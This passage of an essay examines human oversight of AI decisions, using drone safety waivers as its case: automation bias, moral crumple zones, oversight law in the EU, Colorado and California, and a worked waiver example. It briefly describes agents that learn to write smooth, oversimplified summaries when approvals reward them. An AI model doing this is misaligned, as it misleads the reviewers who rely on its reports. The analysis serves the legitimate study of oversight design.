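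The person who signs can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), called a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The blame protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve was stuck open, but the operators thought it had closed because of a control-room light that showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

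A reviewer who signs 400 waivers a day on an AI's recommendation is in a similar position. If a drone crashes, investigators will find the reviewer's name on the form and may not ask which manager allowed only 72 seconds per file.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate her idea, so they do not show how often operators are blamed this way. Some operators do deserve part of the blame, because they had some control, even if it was limited. But her idea qualifies the argument that someone must answer for the risk, because a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the time and information to make it properly and the power to refuse.

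Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that the evidence gives little reason to think people can do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government can present the human as the safeguard and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all.

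Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case democratically before the agency could go ahead. Green did not conclude that algorithms should decide alone, and for a waiver office the proposal counts against an untested AI as much as against a nominal human check. It would be a heavy burden for a small office, though. Some oversight also does work. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI had a higher catch rate than pairs of radiologists without it.

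The decisions best suited to AI final authority are numerous, easy to reverse and do little harm if wrong. One example is renewing permission for an unchanged flight over empty farmland. A human reviewer would seldom find anything wrong with such renewals and would probably soon stop reading them. The danger is that people will use each year without an incident to justify adding slightly riskier flights, a pattern similar to the normalisation of deviance at NASA. An expiry date on the AI's authority would at least force someone to justify each extension.

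### Agents that are easier to oversee

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers could redesign AI agents to support the people who oversee them. They write that overseeing an agent currently weakens the skills needed to oversee it, much as Bainbridge warned. Training could make this worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who approves whatever reads smoothly will teach the agent to write smooth, oversimplified summaries, which make careful reading even less likely.

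They would have agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and present related actions together. At high-stakes moments, the agent would ask the user a question, such as what assumption their approval rests on. Employers would schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI and plant known errors. A reviewer who missed one might get a rest or retraining. Employers could also log whether reviewers speed up, disagree less or stop asking for evidence, though Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might misuse these logs to rate staff.

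Critics might reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already running, rather than judge a page. They also reject the argument that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because nobody has demonstrated such reliability and current rules require oversight anyway. The point about rules is weak because, as Green complained, a rule that requires oversight does not show that the oversight works.

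The paper makes an argument and lists remedies, but it does not test them together. One remedy, recording one's own view before seeing the AI's, did not make doctors more accurate in the heart-sound experiment. Another, that the person who approves should not benefit from the approval, looks more useful for waivers. Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint under such a rule. But a programmer working alone can't follow it, because the only person available to check the agent's work also wants it finished.

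Oversight can also start earlier. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who revise plans with their agents before the agents begin work. A waiver reviewer could discuss a route with an operator before the operator pays for a safety case, while the route is still easy to change. But a reviewer who has helped choose the route may find it harder to refuse later, so someone else should probably decide whether to grant the waiver.

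### Refusing is easier to delegate than approving

A compromise is to let the AI refuse a request or escalate it to a person, but never waive a serious requirement. An applicant who is wrongly refused loses time and will probably appeal, whereas the people endangered by a wrong approval may not know about it. A refusal also leaves the ordinary rule in force, and the people with legal authority who made that rule have a good claim to be the ones who suspend it. This arrangement also limits manipulation, because an applicant who words a request to fool the AI can only get it sent to a human reviewer.

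Refusals can do harm too. If a drone would replace a more dangerous helicopter flight, refusing the waiver means the more dangerous flight continues. An AI that refuses too readily could also lead applicants to give up applying, or to fly without permission. Applicants therefore need a quick way to appeal to a person.

The more serious difficulty is that effective screening by the AI makes the human's task harder, because people miss more when danger is rarer. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and that the AI refuses 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. The human then receives about 892 requests, of which 1.1 are dangerous on average, so prevalence has fallen from one in 100 to about one in 800. Each request also arrives with the AI's implied approval. Dividing the work this way succeeds only if the requirements reserved for a person are few enough for that person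 to study every request.

### What the law requires

Most legal rules on human oversight were written for decisions about individuals, such as those on loans and jobs. These rules may not apply to safety waivers, but they show what a legal system can treat as a genuine review.

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on the output too much.

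Awareness is a modest goal, since explaining automation bias to Skitka's students made them follow wrong advice less often but did not help them when the aid gave no warning. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness. They also point out that the duty falls mainly on suppliers, although the bias depends partly on the setting in which people use the system. A supplier can't, for example, prevent an employer from allowing only 72 seconds per file.

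Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it could allow an AI to have the final say if people can still monitor and stop the system. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can drop this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

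These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028. Annex III does not list safety waivers as such, so Article 14 would probably not cover an AI that advises on them unless it also served a listed purpose.

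Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

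According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, regulators do not let a company get around the word "solely" by having an employee click on every decision. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court reasoned that people would lose protection if it accepted this argument, because the lender usually could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to. By the same logic, if a waiver office nearly always follows an AI's risk rating, that rating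 is effectively the decision, no matter who signs the waiver. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026.

Colorado defines genuine review in more detail. Under *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, people can ask for "meaningful human review" when an automated system has materially influenced a decision against them. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The company has to offer the review only as far as is commercially reasonable.

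PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) confirms that the state's Department of Law has adopted detailed rules under the act. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the version of 18 November. Under these rules, an AI's score, rank or recommendation for a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the employer looked at it before or during that decision. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise. One example in the rules is a hiring manager who reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies even to this manager, who can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, whereas a manager who simply hires the candidate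 at the top of the AI's list cannot.

The presumption puts the burden of proof on the party with the evidence, since only the employer knows what the manager read. It also fits the experiment in which doctors abandoned correct answers after seeing an AI's wrong ones. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft of the presumption went beyond the statute. The objection has some force, because the statute covers an output only if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, and a manager can see a score without using it.

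California's rules, which take effect on the same day, apply only when a system makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A reviewer counts as involved if they can interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A careful reviewer therefore takes the system outside California's rules, whereas in Colorado the employer must be able to prove that the reviewer was careful.

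Employers can also rebut Colorado's presumption partly by showing that they made a decision inconsistent with the AI's output. This is weak evidence of care, because a reviewer who occasionally overruled the AI at random would produce it too. A larger gap is that the statute largely exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. An AI summary that leaves out a failed battery test could mislead a reviewer as badly as a wrong score.

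The Colorado rules were not yet final in early December, according to Staney, and a court order in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision.

Colorado's right to human review and Article 22 mainly help people who object to a decision about themselves. A family under a drone's route has not applied for anything, and a wrongly approved waiver does not deny them a loan or job. For safety waivers, wrongly approving an application is more dangerous than wrongly denying one, so an office that copied these laws would give the most protection to the applicant.

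### A drone flight past a school

Suppose an operator wants a waiver to fly blood samples by drone between two clinics, beyond the pilot's sight, every weekday from January to March. The route passes a school. The application is 140 pages long, and its battery tests only go down to 5°C, although January mornings there can be as cold as −10°C.

| | Human has final authority | AI has final authority over routine classes | AI may refuse, but only a person may waive |
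|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | The analyst | The analyst, because the school makes this flight non-routine | The AI or the analyst |
| Who may approve | The analyst | The analyst (the AI, if the route crossed only farmland) | The analyst |
| What the AI does | Gives advice | Decides routine requests and passes on the rest | Checks the file, then refuses or escalates it |
| Main weakness | The analyst may defer to the advice | The AI may mistake the flight for a routine one | The analyst sees very few dangerous requests |

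In all three arrangements, a person decides whether to approve this flight. They differ in what happens before that decision and in who would approve a safer flight. An office could reduce the risk of misclassification by defining routine flights with a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance from any building on an official map, instead of asking the AI to judge.

Under the third arrangement, the AI compares the battery tests with local temperatures and refuses the request, citing the missing cold-weather test. The operator can appeal to a person or supply the test. If the operator sends results down to −5°C, the AI escalates the file with a note that colder mornings remain untested.

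The analyst must not work for the operator or have helped to plan the route. Just reading the file once takes about three hours, so the office sets aside a day. The analyst records a provisional decision before seeing the AI's risk rating, so that the office can later see whether the rating changed it. The analyst then approves the flights on condition that the drone does not fly in temperatures below −5°C or while children are arriving at or leaving the school.

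The office should record enough for a stranger to reconstruct the decision:

- the requirement waived, the conditions, and the name of the person who approved it
- the documents the analyst opened and the time spent on them
- the AI's version, its rating and its reasons for the first refusal
- the analyst's provisional and final decisions, with the reasons for any change
- the risks the analyst accepted, and why the benefit to the clinics justified them

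The last item matters most to the people under the route, because it shows whether anyone weighed their interests. Colorado's act requires companies to keep records of covered decisions for at least three years, which would be a sensible minimum here too. These records would also protect the analyst from becoming a moral crumple zone, since they would show how much time and information the office gave the analyst.

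The waiver should expire on 31 March, when the flights end, or sooner if the operator changes the battery, the aircraft or the route. The AI could be allowed to suspend it immediately after an incident, because suspension restores the ordinary rule. Only a person could then reinstate it.

If the operator applies again next winter, it will probably cite its safe record. But even 200 flights without an accident would be compatible with a risk as high as 1.5% per flight, which is too high beside a school. The analyst should therefore ask for new evidence, such as measurements of the charge left in the batteries on the coldest mornings.
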